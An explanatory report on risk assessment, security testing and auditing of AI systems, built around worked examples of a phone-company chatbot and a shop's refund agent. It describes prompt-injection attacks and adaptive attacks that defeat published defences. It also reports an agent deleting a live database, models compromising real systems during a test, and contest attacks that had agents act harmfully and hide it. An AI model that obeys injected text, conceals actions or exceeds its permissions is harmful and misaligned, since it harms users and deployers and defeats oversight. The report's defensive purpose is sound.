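# Risk Assessment and Security Auditing of AI Systems Inside Organisations, and the Absence of Mandated Audits

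## What it means to assess, test and audit an AI system

An AI audit is an examination, by a qualified party, of whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets a given standard or matches what the organisation claims. Companies and public bodies use audits, along with risk assessment, testing and verification, to find out what could go wrong with the AI they build or use and whether their safeguards work. People use these terms loosely, so a company that reports having "assessed" its chatbot may mean an afternoon of trial questions or a month of inspection by outsiders.

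To see how these terms differ, suppose a phone company puts a chatbot on its website. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The company rents the model from an AI firm and lets the chatbot look up accounts to answer questions about bills. The company then states publicly that the chatbot cannot reveal a customer's records to anyone else. Someone has to measure whether that is true, someone has to verify the claim, and someone may have to give an opinion on it that people outside the company can rely on.

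### From risk assessment to assurance

Risk assessment comes before any testing. It means identifying what could go wrong with a system, estimating how likely and how harmful it is, and deciding what to do about it. Staff at the phone company would list the ways a record could reach the wrong person, estimate how often each might happen and how much damage it would do, and choose controls. A control is a technical or organisational measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe, such as a login page or a rule that an employee reads a sample of the chatbot's conversations every week. The risk that remains once the controls are in place is called the residual risk, and someone with the authority to do so must accept or reject it. Rejecting it can mean not launching the chatbot.

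*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that operates it. For example, a tester might ask a chatbot a thousand questions and count the replies that contain a stranger's data. Red teaming is a more adversarial kind of evaluation. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Glossary of Terms* (2024) describes it as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities, most often by dedicated teams that adopt an attacker's methods.

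Verification is narrower and means confirming whether a specific claim is true. If the tester finds four leaks in a thousand tries, the phone company's claim is false, but finding none would not prove it, because "cannot" covers every conversation anybody might ever have with the chatbot. A careful verifier would therefore also examine how the company connected the chatbot to its database. A chatbot that can open every account might leak any of them, while one that can open only the logged-in customer's account cannot fetch anybody else's, whatever text it produces.

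An audit draws on both activities. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims, meant to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. The phone company's auditor would read the test results, rerun some tests, inspect the database permissions, talk to the staff who handle complaints, and then write an opinion.

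The scope of an audit depends on the engagement. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* describes a range from checking claims about, for example, accuracy to a comprehensive review of governance, architecture and applications. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) states that an audit should, at a minimum, be able to validate claims about a system's performance and limitations, and about the controls that govern it. The audit questions in NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) are more demanding. They cover whether the system is fit for purpose where people will use it, whether the organisation has reduced the risks enough, and whether the system is reviewed by someone inside the organisation who has real power and had no direct part in building or running it.

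An audit opinion is only as reliable as the standard the auditor uses. An auditor who checked only that the phone company has a written privacy policy could issue a clean report on a chatbot that leaks data every day. The legal scholars Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu coined the term "audit-washing" for the use of weak criteria to misrepresent what an AI system is like, and organisations that commented on NTIA's inquiry raised the same concern.

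An audit is supposed to provide assurance, which NTIA explains as "justified confidence" that a system works in a trustworthy way and as claimed. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to grade this confidence. They also warn of an "expectations gap" between what the public believes an audit guarantees and what auditors undertake. For example, a customer who hears that a chatbot passed its audit may conclude that no record will ever leak, when the auditor undertook something much narrower, such as looking for leaks by stated methods, on stated dates, in one version of the software.

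### Who does the checking

Standards bodies sort checks by who carries them out. In a first-party check, a company examines its own product. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser, according to *second-party conformity assessment activity* (2013), an entry in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary. A third-party check is done by someone independent of both the provider and those user interests, according to Electropedia's *third-party conformity assessment activity* (2013). The phone company is a first party when it tests its own chatbot and a second party when it tries out the AI firm's model before signing the contract.

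American policy writing makes these terms a little less clear. NTIA's phrase "contracted second party" suggests a firm hired by the company under examination, but under the international definition a hired firm can still be a third party if it is independent. NTIA also reserves the word "audit" for independent evaluations, but many companies have an internal audit unit, separate from the teams it examines, that checks controls and reports to the board. "Outside audit" is therefore a clearer term for an audit by an organisation independent of the company.

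Internal assessors have access to the company's records, staff and unreleased versions of the product, and NTIA judged in 2024 that internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones. It also thought that pressure to open internal evaluations to outsiders could backfire by making companies examine themselves less rigorously. But a company that assesses its own product has reasons to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on safety teams to narrow a review or sign it off early so that a product ships on time, and to groupthink in close-knit teams even without such pressure. As evidence for outside testing, they cite British and American government institutes that tested models before release and found problems, which the developers then fixed. This is good evidence that outsiders find problems insiders miss, but it doesn't show how much outsiders miss, and most of them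 have only public information and public products to work from.

Some separation between assessors is possible even within a single organisation. *AI RMF 1.0*, the voluntary risk management framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, recommends that the people who verify and validate a system ideally be different from those who test and evaluate it.

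The phone company did not build its model, so it shares responsibility for the system with the AI firm that did. The AI firm is the developer, meaning an organisation that trains or substantially extends an AI model, and it determines what the model learns. The phone company is the deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or products, and it decides which database to connect, what instructions to give the chatbot and who may log in. Neither can vouch for the whole system. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model, and they accept that auditing the developer does not replace checks in the particular setting where a deployer uses the model. NIST adds that bought-in technology may be opaque, and that the supplier's tolerance for risk may differ from the buyer's.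 NIST's list of the parties involved also includes people affected by a system they never use, such as a customer who has never opened the chatbot but has a record in the database.

### Safety and security

Security concerns people who attack or steal the system, while safety concerns harm that the system itself causes without an attacker. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two by intent, using the example of a message sent from one person to another. Noise can garble the message, so the sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. If the number doesn't match the text on arrival, the receiver knows that something went wrong. A person who alters the message on purpose may do the same damage, but can also compute a new checksum to match, so protecting against tampering requires a code that depends on a secret key.

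Safety and security are also distinct in AI systems. Lin and colleagues note that a self-driving car may be safe in normal conditions but open to remote hacking, and that a medical system may guard its data well but be unsafe because of bias. The phone company's chatbot has a safety fault if it mixes up two customers who share a name, while it is a security breach if a thief copies the customer database or the model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model).

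A failure is harder to classify as one of safety or security when someone causes it just by persuading the chatbot. Suppose a visitor falsely claims to be a technician who needs a neighbour's last ten bills, and the chatbot supplies them. By the test of intent this is a security failure, because there is an attacker. But the visitor succeeded without breaking into anything, because training had left the model too ready to believe what people tell it. Lin and colleagues recognise that an attack can cause a safety failure, and that a safety flaw, such as a model's "overly trusting nature", makes attacks easier. A fix for one kind of harmful reply may also open a new way past the defences.

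Writers also disagree about whether deliberate misuse is a security or a safety problem. Lin and colleagues call it a security problem when an attacker tricks a model into writing malicious code. Brundage and colleagues count harm that users cause intentionally under safety, and keep "security" for protecting the system, its infrastructure and its data. A phone company that buys a "security audit" in this narrower sense may find afterwards that nobody checked what an ordinary visitor can persuade the chatbot to do, so the contract has to name the harms the audit will cover.

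### Why an ordinary IT security audit falls short

An ordinary IT security audit compares a computer system with a specification or a list of required controls. The auditor checks who holds which permissions, whether the company installs software updates and encrypts stored data, and whether known weaknesses remain. These checks still matter for AI because a language model runs inside ordinary software on ordinary servers. The database permissions that decide the phone company's case, for example, are a standard item in such an audit. But NIST found that the guidance available before its framework did not comprehensively cover attacks specific to machine learning, such as extracting a copy of a model by querying it. Adding a few items to the checklist would not solve this problem.

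One reason is that a language model acquires its behaviour in training, rather than from rules written by programmers. An auditor can compare a billing program's code with the rules it is meant to follow, but a model's behaviour is spread over billions of numbers, none of which stands for "do not reveal records". According to NIST, the consequences include greater opacity, failures that are harder to predict, and difficulty in determining what to test. Reading the code is not enough, so the auditor has to observe what the system does.

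Testing by observation is also difficult because outputs vary. Language models usually choose their words with an element of chance, so the same question can produce a harmless reply one time and a leak the next. Even a long run of clean results does not rule out leaks. If every conversation has the same probability p of a leak, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n. A tester who sees no leak in 1,000 tests can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent. At 100,000 conversations a day, that could still mean some 300 leaks daily.

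The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the real ones, which may not hold when attackers choose their questions carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research, cites work in which merely rephrasing a harmful request, for instance in the past tense, bypassed a model's safety training. It concludes that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a system may fail.

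Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that the system follows the attacker. David C's example, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview. The article compares this with SQL injection, an attack that uses SQL, a language for giving commands to databases. On a carelessly built website, a visitor can type part of a command into a box meant for a name, and the database will run it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the typed text so that the database can never treat the text as a command. Language models have no such separation. The phone company's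 instructions, the customer's question and any document that the chatbot reads all arrive as one stream of text, and the model predicts what comes next.

David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way programmers can mitigate SQL injection. A filter that blocks known phrases is weak protection because an attacker can keep rewording the attack. He recommends that organisations treat prompt injection as a residual risk and limit what a successful attack can achieve. One rule, which he credits to an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing text from a party should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, a chatbot would have no access to customer accounts while reading a stranger's email. If the remaining risk is too great, a language model may be the wrong tool. For an auditor, confirming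 that an input filter is installed matters less than establishing what the chatbot could do if the filter failed.

The last difficulty is that audit findings can go out of date. Developers update models, deployers rewrite instructions and connect new tools, and users find new uses. NIST warns that changes during training, even unintentional ones, may fundamentally alter how a system performs, and that data can become outdated. Ordinary software changes too, but a programmer can usually tell which functions an edit affects. Brundage and colleagues expect that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They want audit findings to state the conditions under which they are valid and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. On that view, an audit opinion issued in March on the phone company's chatbot could expire in April if the AI firm replaced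 the underlying model.

### The position in December 2026

Most security auditing of AI is voluntary. The notable American exception so far is an Illinois law that requires yearly independent audits of large AI companies from 2028 (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). NTIA recommended in March 2024 that the US government require audits of designated high-risk systems. Under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies are to hire outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

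## How an organisation assesses the risks of an AI system it uses

An organisation can assess the risks of an AI system it uses in eight steps, starting with a list of all the AI it has and ending with a rule for when to repeat the assessment. Each step relies on the one before it. For example, the organisation won't model the threats to a tool that is missing from its list, and it can't estimate the harm a system could cause without knowing what the system has permission to do.

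Suppose an online shop connects an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text, to its customer service inbox. The agent reads each email, looks up the order and, if the complaint seems fair, pays a refund without human approval. To decide whether to allow this, the shop's managers would assess the risks as follows.

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Purchase records, network logs, interviews with staff | A list of AI systems, each with an owner |
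| Description | Settings, contracts and access rights | An account of what the system reads and what it can do |
| Assets and people | The description | A list of what the shop could lose and who could suffer |
| Threat modelling | The description, the assets, catalogues of known attacks | Specific routes from an attack or an error to a loss |
| Estimation | The routes, test results, past incidents | A likelihood and a loss for each route, with a range |
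| Choice of controls | The estimates and the price of each control | Controls, each with an owner and a deadline |
| Acceptance | The estimate with the controls in place | A signed decision to run, restrict or stop the system |
| Reassessment | Changes, incidents, newly published attacks | A revised assessment |

### The main guides and their current versions

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers rules, roles and culture, "map" covers the system's setting and what could go wrong there, "measure" covers analysis, and "manage" covers what to do about the results. The inventory falls under govern, the next three steps under map, estimation under measure and the rest under manage. Version 1.0 is still current, but a revision is under way, partly because the White House, in a July 2025 plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation,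 climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

The framework is broad, and NIST has two newer projects that go into the security detail. Neither is finished. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, work through NIST's general cybersecurity framework line by line and note what AI changes. For securing AI systems, they give first priority to identifying the new vulnerabilities and threats, while for choosing and tracking the responses they advise standard practice. An organisation with a competent security team therefore has less to learn than the volume of guidance suggests. The text is a preliminary draft, and according to NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* the agency is still reviewing comments on it. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term that an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use instead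 of "AI".)

The other project is a set of control overlays. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and adapts them to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. So far the agency has released only a concept paper and, in NIST (2026), an annotated outline for predictive AI, which scores or classifies things, so the shop would find no finished overlay for its email agent.

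The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish joint standards on AI. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (ISO/IEC 23894, 2023) explains how to fit AI into an organisation's existing risk management. It follows the structure of ISO 31000, a standard for managing any kind of risk, and adds points specific to AI. The European edition (ISO/IEC, 2024) is identical. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, and companies can pay to be certified against it. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005, 2025) covers effects on individuals and society.

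Assessors can look up attacks and risks in two catalogues that are updated more often than any standard. *ATLAS* (MITRE, 2026), from a US non-profit research organisation, describes the techniques that attackers use against AI systems; the July 2026 release groups them under 16 goals. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked lists of ten risks. It released its current list for applications built on language models, *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026), in August 2026. It introduced a separate list for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), in December 2025.

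### Listing and describing the systems

When an inventory fails, it is usually because it leaves out some AI systems. Megas and colleagues note that suppliers increasingly build AI into products that organisations already own, and that AI can be hard to spot in bought software. The shop might list its refund agent but miss the summarising feature that an update added to its accounting package.

Staff also use AI tools that nobody approved, a practice often called shadow AI. An employee who pastes a customer's complaint into a free chatbot for help with the reply leaves no purchase record. Megas and colleagues suggest sorting network traffic by whether it comes from people inside the organisation, ordinary automated processes, AI tools, or outside the organisation. This could reveal an unapproved chatbot on an office computer, but it would miss one on the employee's own phone. The organisation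 therefore also has to ask staff, who are more likely to answer honestly if the answer won't get them into trouble.

The same draft recommends that inventories include agents, the keys that give programs access to a model, connections to other software, and permissions. This detail helps in the second step, where the common mistake is to record what a system is for instead of what it can do. The shop's manager would describe the agent as refunding people whose parcels never arrived, but an attacker will care that its login to the payment system may let it refund any order, in any amount, to any card.

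ISO/IEC 42005 has separate headings for intended and unintended uses, and for the places and languages in which people will use a system. If the shop tested its agent only on English emails but sells to customers in Poland, the description should say so, because the shop is unlikely to notice the gap at a later step.

### What the organisation could lose, and how

In the third step, the organisation identifies what is at stake and for whom. A security team will naturally think of the shop's money, customer database and reputation. ISO/IEC also directs attention to the people the system affects directly, to other interested parties, and to benefits as well as harms. In the shop's case, those people include the honest customer whose refund the agent wrongly refuses. She may lose $60 and have no human to complain to. Her loss will look like a saving in the shop's accounts, so an assessment that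 counts only the company's losses would score an overly strict agent as a success.

Threat modelling then works out how these assets could be harmed. A useful entry describes each step from cause to loss. For example, a stranger sends an email containing hidden instructions, and the agent follows them, using a login that allows refunds on other people's orders to pay out $40,000 before anyone checks. An entry that reads only "Prompt injection: high" is much less useful because it doesn't identify what to fix.

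An assessor can use ATLAS to look for routes of attack by taking each of MITRE's 16 attacker goals in turn and asking how someone might pursue it against the system. The goals range from gathering information about the target to stealing data or doing damage. Each technique is also labelled by the evidence that it has been used. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if researchers have made it work in a research or academic setting, "demonstrated" if it has succeeded in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it. The labels help an assessor who has many techniques to consider and little time. They don't show how often a technique is used, since a single use by one attacker is enough for it to count as realized.

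It is even more helpful to know which techniques many attacks share. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) reports on incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. MITRE's team matched the incidents to ATLAS techniques, mapped the sequence of each attack, and looked for the chokepoints attackers relied on. At the shop, however an attacker fools the agent, every theft of refund money has to pass through the payment system, so a control there also works against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

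Threat modelling often goes wrong when the assessor just ticks off the items on a top ten list. It also goes wrong when the assessor considers only attackers. OWASP moved misinformation, meaning false or misleading output that seems credible, from ninth place to seventh in its 2026 list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that misinformation is among the top threats by number of incidents. The refund agent could misread the returns policy and pay every customer whose parcel came a day late, without any attacker being involved.

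### The main AI-specific threats

SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the first five entries on the OWASP list as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, and data and model poisoning. Theft of model weights has no entry of its own, probably because most organisations that build on a language model rent it and don't have its weights.

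Prompt injection is the obvious threat to the refund agent, since anyone can email it. Practitioners have ranked it first in three consecutive editions of OWASP's top ten, yet OWASP found that it would not make the list on recorded incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the foundation as explaining that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrate the threat. The better reason to take prompt injection seriously is that it has no complete fix.

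Poisoned training data changes how a model behaves without anyone touching the software around it. Megas and colleagues describe a model that watches a network for intruders and keeps learning from daily activity. An attacker repeatedly sets off its alarm without doing harm, until the model learns that these are false alarms and stops warning the operators. MITRE also lists poisoned data among the ways an attacker can keep access to a system after the victim has changed the passwords. If the shop trains its agent on past refunds, the agent learns from every unnoticed fraud to pay similar claims. In a related attack on agents that keep notes between conversations, somebody plants a false note that the agent later treats as fact.

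Theft of a model's weights matters most to developers and to organisations that have trained their own model on private data. The thief gets a valuable product and can practise attacks on it, trying thousands of wordings without the owner seeing any of them. MITRE notes that attackers can prepare some attacks offline, which makes them hard to stop. An attacker may also imitate a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. OWASP lists this under "unbounded consumption" and recommends limiting how many requests one source can make. The shop rents its model, so it need only note the threat and ask the supplier about it.

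Data can leak without any theft when users enter personal details or passwords into a system that later reveals them to someone else. According to Infosecurity Magazine, practitioners' fears about this threat closely match the incident records, so an assessor can put more trust in the ranking. Prompt injection can also cause leaks. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, hidden instructions could make the assistant send out private data. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* describes the attack as "zero-click", meaning the victim did not have to click on anything.

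A compromised supplier can defeat the precautions of everyone downstream. AI systems depend on outsiders for data, computing power, software and models, and Megas and colleagues want organisations to give the origin of data as much weight as the origin of software and hardware. They also advise buyers to ask suppliers about training and evaluation methods before signing, and to read the terms on who owns the data. In 2025 an attacker slipped malicious instructions into Amazon Q, a coding assistant. Cycode put its installs at more than 950,000, which indicates how far the attack could have spread but not how much damage it did. An agent's suppliers include the maker of each tool it connects to while running, and a tool can change after the buyer has checked it.

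An agent with excessive permissions can turn a mistake in its text into a harmful action. OWASP calls this problem excessive agency, moved it from sixth place to third in its risk ranking in 2026, and traces it to three causes. The refund agent has excessive functionality if it can delete emails when it only needs to read them, excessive permissions if it can refund orders that the sender did not place, and excessive autonomy if it can pay large sums without anyone's approval. In the announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity called it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. Zenity sells agent security, but MITRE independently warns that agents are attractive targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. In 2025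 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database, a case that Sotiropoulos and colleagues list under "rogue agents".

### Estimating the risk of the refund agent

The organisation estimates a likelihood and a loss for each route. Suppose the shop in the invented example expects N = 20 prompt injection attacks a year, each with a probability p = 5% of succeeding, and each success costs L = $40,000. The expected annual loss is N × p × L, or 20 × 0.05 × $40,000 = $40,000. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N, or 1 − 0.95^20, which is about 64%.

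If a control cuts the success rate to 1%, the expected loss falls to $8,000 and the chance of at least one success falls to 18%. The control saves an average of $32,000 a year, so it looks worth buying at $15,000 a year.

The 5% estimate is uncertain because few firms have measured how often attacks on their own systems succeed. The shop might defend any figure between 0.5% and 20%.

| Success rate per attack | Expected loss per year | Chance of at least one success |
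|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $4,000 | 10% |
| 1% | $8,000 | 18% |
| 5% | $40,000 | 64% |
| 20% | $160,000 | 99% |

The estimated annual loss varies by a factor of 40. A control that stops four attacks in five would save $3,200 a year at the low end and $128,000 at the high end, so spending $15,000 on it is worthwhile only if the true figure is high enough. The usual mistake at this step is to choose 5% because it seems reasonable and report "$40,000" to the board without the range. An organisation can narrow the range by testing the agent with realistic attacks, but not by using public incident counts, which fit poorly with experts' view of prompt injection.

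The assumption that each email succeeds or fails independently may also be wrong, because attackers copy what works. Suppose all 20 emails in a year use the same trick, and there is a 5% chance that it always fools the agent and a 95% chance that it never does. The expected loss is still $40,000, but there is now a 5% chance of losing $800,000 and a 95% chance of losing nothing. A large retailer might not care about the difference, but a small shop could go bankrupt, and the expected loss doesn't reflect that risk.

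### Coloured matrices and numerical estimates

Organisations often use a risk matrix instead of arithmetic. The matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other, and each cell is green, amber or red. The assessor places each risk in a cell.

Critics object that a matrix hides important differences. For example, a matrix might have three bands of likelihood, divided at 10% and 50% a year, and three bands of impact, divided at $10,000 and $100,000. The refund agent would fall in the same cell whether 5% or 20% of attacks succeeded, because in both cases the chance of at least one success in a year is above 50% and each success costs $40,000. A control that cut the success rate from 20% to 5% would save $120,000 a year without moving the agent to a different cell.

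A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. A 45% chance of losing $90,000 falls in the middle band for both likelihood and impact, with an expected loss of $40,500. A 55% chance of losing $11,000 falls in the top band for likelihood and the middle band for impact, so the matrix rates it higher, though its expected loss is only $6,050. Moving the boundaries would fix this pair but misorder some other pair. Some organisations label the bands with words such as "likely" without giving percentages, so two managers can choose the same cell with different probabilities in mind.

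Defenders of the matrix reply that it is quick and that people without statistical training can use it. They also say that it avoids false precision, since a team that cannot tell 5% from 20% should not report a dollar figure. These arguments have some merit, and numerical estimates have their own faults. The inputs may be guesses that look like measurements once they are in a spreadsheet. Attackers adapt, so last year's success rate may not hold. Some harms are also hard to price, such as the exposure of a customer's home address to a violent former partner.

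Advocates of numbers answer that a matrix rests on the same guesses but makes them harder to see. If two people write down 1% and 20%, they know that they disagree and can test their estimates. They can also report a range, as in the refund example, which shows their uncertainty more clearly than a colour does. The advocates have the better argument here. A matrix is good enough for sorting forty systems into those that need a closer look and those that don't. To decide whether to spend $15,000 on a control, however, the organisation needs numbers with ranges. Alongside them, it should describe in words the harms it cannot put a price on, so that they are not treated as zero.

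### Choosing controls and accepting what remains

The shop's natural first purchase to protect the refund agent is a filter that looks for suspicious emails. The filter lowers the success rate of attacks, which is the number the shop knows least about. David C advises assuming that some attacks will succeed and limiting what they can achieve. OWASP gives the same advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine. For agents, this means giving them fewer tools, with less functionality and narrower permissions.

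The refund example shows why this is good advice. Suppose the payment software refuses to pay more than $2,000 a day in automatic refunds, and an employee reviews each day's refunds before the next day's begin. A successful attack then costs the shop about $2,000 instead of $40,000, provided that the employee notices it. The expected loss is $2,000 a year at a 5% success rate and $8,000 at 20%, which is the same loss as with a filter that cut the success rate to 1%. Because the loss is tolerable across this whole range, the shop can decide to use the cap before measuring the success rate.

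On a busy day the cap will make honest customers wait for their money, and a malicious customer could use up the allowance on purpose. The payment software has to enforce the cap, because an instruction telling the model never to refund more than $2,000 is only text, and an attacker's email can persuade the model to ignore it. The Agent Control Standard, which the OWASP GenAI Security Project took over in 2026, covers software that enforces limits while an agent is running. Megas and colleagues, writing about AI used for cyber defence, say that organisations should define in advance the conditions for switching off an AI system's autonomy. For example, the shop could decide to suspend automatic payments after three refunds to the same new card, until a person has reviewed them.

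Somebody then has to accept the residual risk. ISO/IEC 42001 requires designated management to approve it, and ISO/IEC's guidance on impact assessment includes an approval process. A named person with the power to refuse should sign. Often the signatory is instead a committee, whose members don't feel responsible, or the project manager, who wants to launch. At the shop, the head of finance is a sensible choice. The document should give the range as well as the middle estimate, list the controls the estimate depends on, and include an expiry date. Someone can then check a decision such as "I accept an expected loss of up to $8,000 a year until 30 June, with the daily cap in place."

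The head of finance can sign to accept a loss of the shop's money, but cannot accept the risk of a leaked address on a customer's behalf. The shop's legal duties towards her stay the same whatever its managers have signed.

### When to assess again

Many organisations review their risks once a year, but a language model can need reassessing more often. Megas and colleagues warn that the effect of even a small change to a model can be impossible to predict without making the change and testing the result. They recommend version control, a running record of every change to the software, settings and training data. The refund agent needs a new assessment when the supplier replaces the underlying model, when the shop connects another tool or raises the cap, and after any incident or near miss. The shop may not hear that the model has been replaced unless the contract requires the supplier to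 tell it.

New attacks can also trigger a reassessment. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS now has monthly releases and that one project helped to add or update more than 45 techniques. Megas and colleagues add that new ways to attack language models often appear first in academic papers, which few customer service departments read. Reassessing for every new technique would take a shop too much time. It could instead have one person check each month's ATLAS release for techniques that apply to the routes of attack on its own system, and reassess when one of them moves from "demonstrated" to "realized".

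## How the security of an AI system is tested

In the online shop's risk assessment, the least certain number was the share of prompt injection attacks that would succeed against the refund agent. The managers guessed 5% but could have justified any figure from 0.5% to 20%. A security test replaces the guess with a measurement. Testers attack the system with the owner's permission, count how often they succeed, and record what each success could have cost.

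Suppose testers send the agent 300 hostile emails, and six of them (2%) produce a fraudulent refund. The shop can then be 95% confident that the true rate for emails of this kind lies between roughly 0.7% and 4.3%. At 20 attacks a year and $40,000 per successful attack, the expected annual loss is between about $6,000 and $34,000, a much narrower range than the earlier $4,000 to $160,000. But the result applies only to emails of this kind, so it depends on who wrote them, what the writers knew and how hard they tried.

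### Scope and rules

The scope of a test is the list of things that testers may attack. For the refund agent, it should include the inbox, the payment login and the order database as well as the model, since a thief will use whichever is easiest. The rules for how testers work might require them to use a copy of the system with invented orders, to stop if they find real customer data, and to report everything they did. The shop cannot give permission to attack other people's computers, so it needs the payment company's agreement before anyone probes that company's servers.

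A misunderstanding about a test's scope can put outsiders at risk. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes tests in which Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the company's evaluation partner, the test environments did have internet access, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. A technical block on outgoing connections would have contained the models despite the misunderstanding.

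### Choosing the attacker to imitate

Testers also have to decide what goals, knowledge and resources to assume the attacker has. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) sorts attackers by their access to the model. Those with the most access have the whole model, including its weights. Others can only send it text, and see either the reply alone or the reply and the probabilities the model used to generate it. A stranger who emails the shop's agent may see even less, perhaps only whether the money arrives.

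Knowing how a defence works also helps an attacker. Nasr and colleagues tested a defence called MELON, which runs the model a second time with the user's request swapped for a harmless one. If the model takes the same action both times, MELON flags an attack in the material the model read. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% with full details of its design.

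The same researchers recommend giving human testers the details of every defence. This makes a system look weaker than it would against an ordinary fraudster, but it is still safer for a risk assessment because a patient criminal can spend a year working out the design, while a tester has perhaps two weeks.

### Automated attack suites

The cheapest test is a fixed suite, which is a stored collection of attacks that a program replays against each new version of the system. A suite is good at catching old weaknesses that return after an update, but it is a poor guide to how the system will handle new attacks, partly because the people who built the defence may have used the same collection.

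Nasr and colleagues showed that testing with a fixed suite of attacks can be misleading. They took 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each with a method suited to it. The success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12. One defence, Spotlighting, marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. Attacks from AgentDojo, a widely used suite, succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but the researchers' own attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. They also tested four programs that scan text for signs of an attack. Three let through more than 90% of the attacks and the fourth let through 71%, although the researchers still think such filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

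Automated attacks can work in a loop, in which a program proposes an attack, observes how the target responds, scores the result and uses the score to write a better version. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses teams of AI agents for this. The agents work in parallel, share notes and can look up the best attempts so far.

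The Google DeepMind team built 100 artificial scenarios for the swarm. In one, an assistant is booking a tutoring session, and the attacker wants it to record somebody's vital signs in a health tracker. The researchers chose goals like this, which need not cause harm, because a model might refuse to send out passwords when it recognises theft, yet obey almost any other order from a stranger. A test that used only malicious goals would miss this weakness.

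Most organisations could not easily repeat this test. Kurakin and colleagues note that most researchers keep their attack programs private for fear of misuse. They found only one adaptive attacker that anyone can download and reproduce, and it had very little success even against an older generation of models. An organisation that scans its agent with a public tool may therefore get a clean result because the tool is weak.

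### Human red teaming

People still find attacks that automated programs miss. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human red teamers as a group succeeded every time. The group came from a contest with more than 500 participants, so the result doesn't show that a typical tester beats the program.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on another contest that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by hiding instructions in emails, web pages, code and other material that an agent would read. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only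 if the agent took a harmful action and gave the user a reply that concealed it.

| Model | Successful share of contest attempts | Successful share when organisers reused winning attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |
| Kimi K2 (with reasoning switched on) | 4.8% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not in the contest | 16% |

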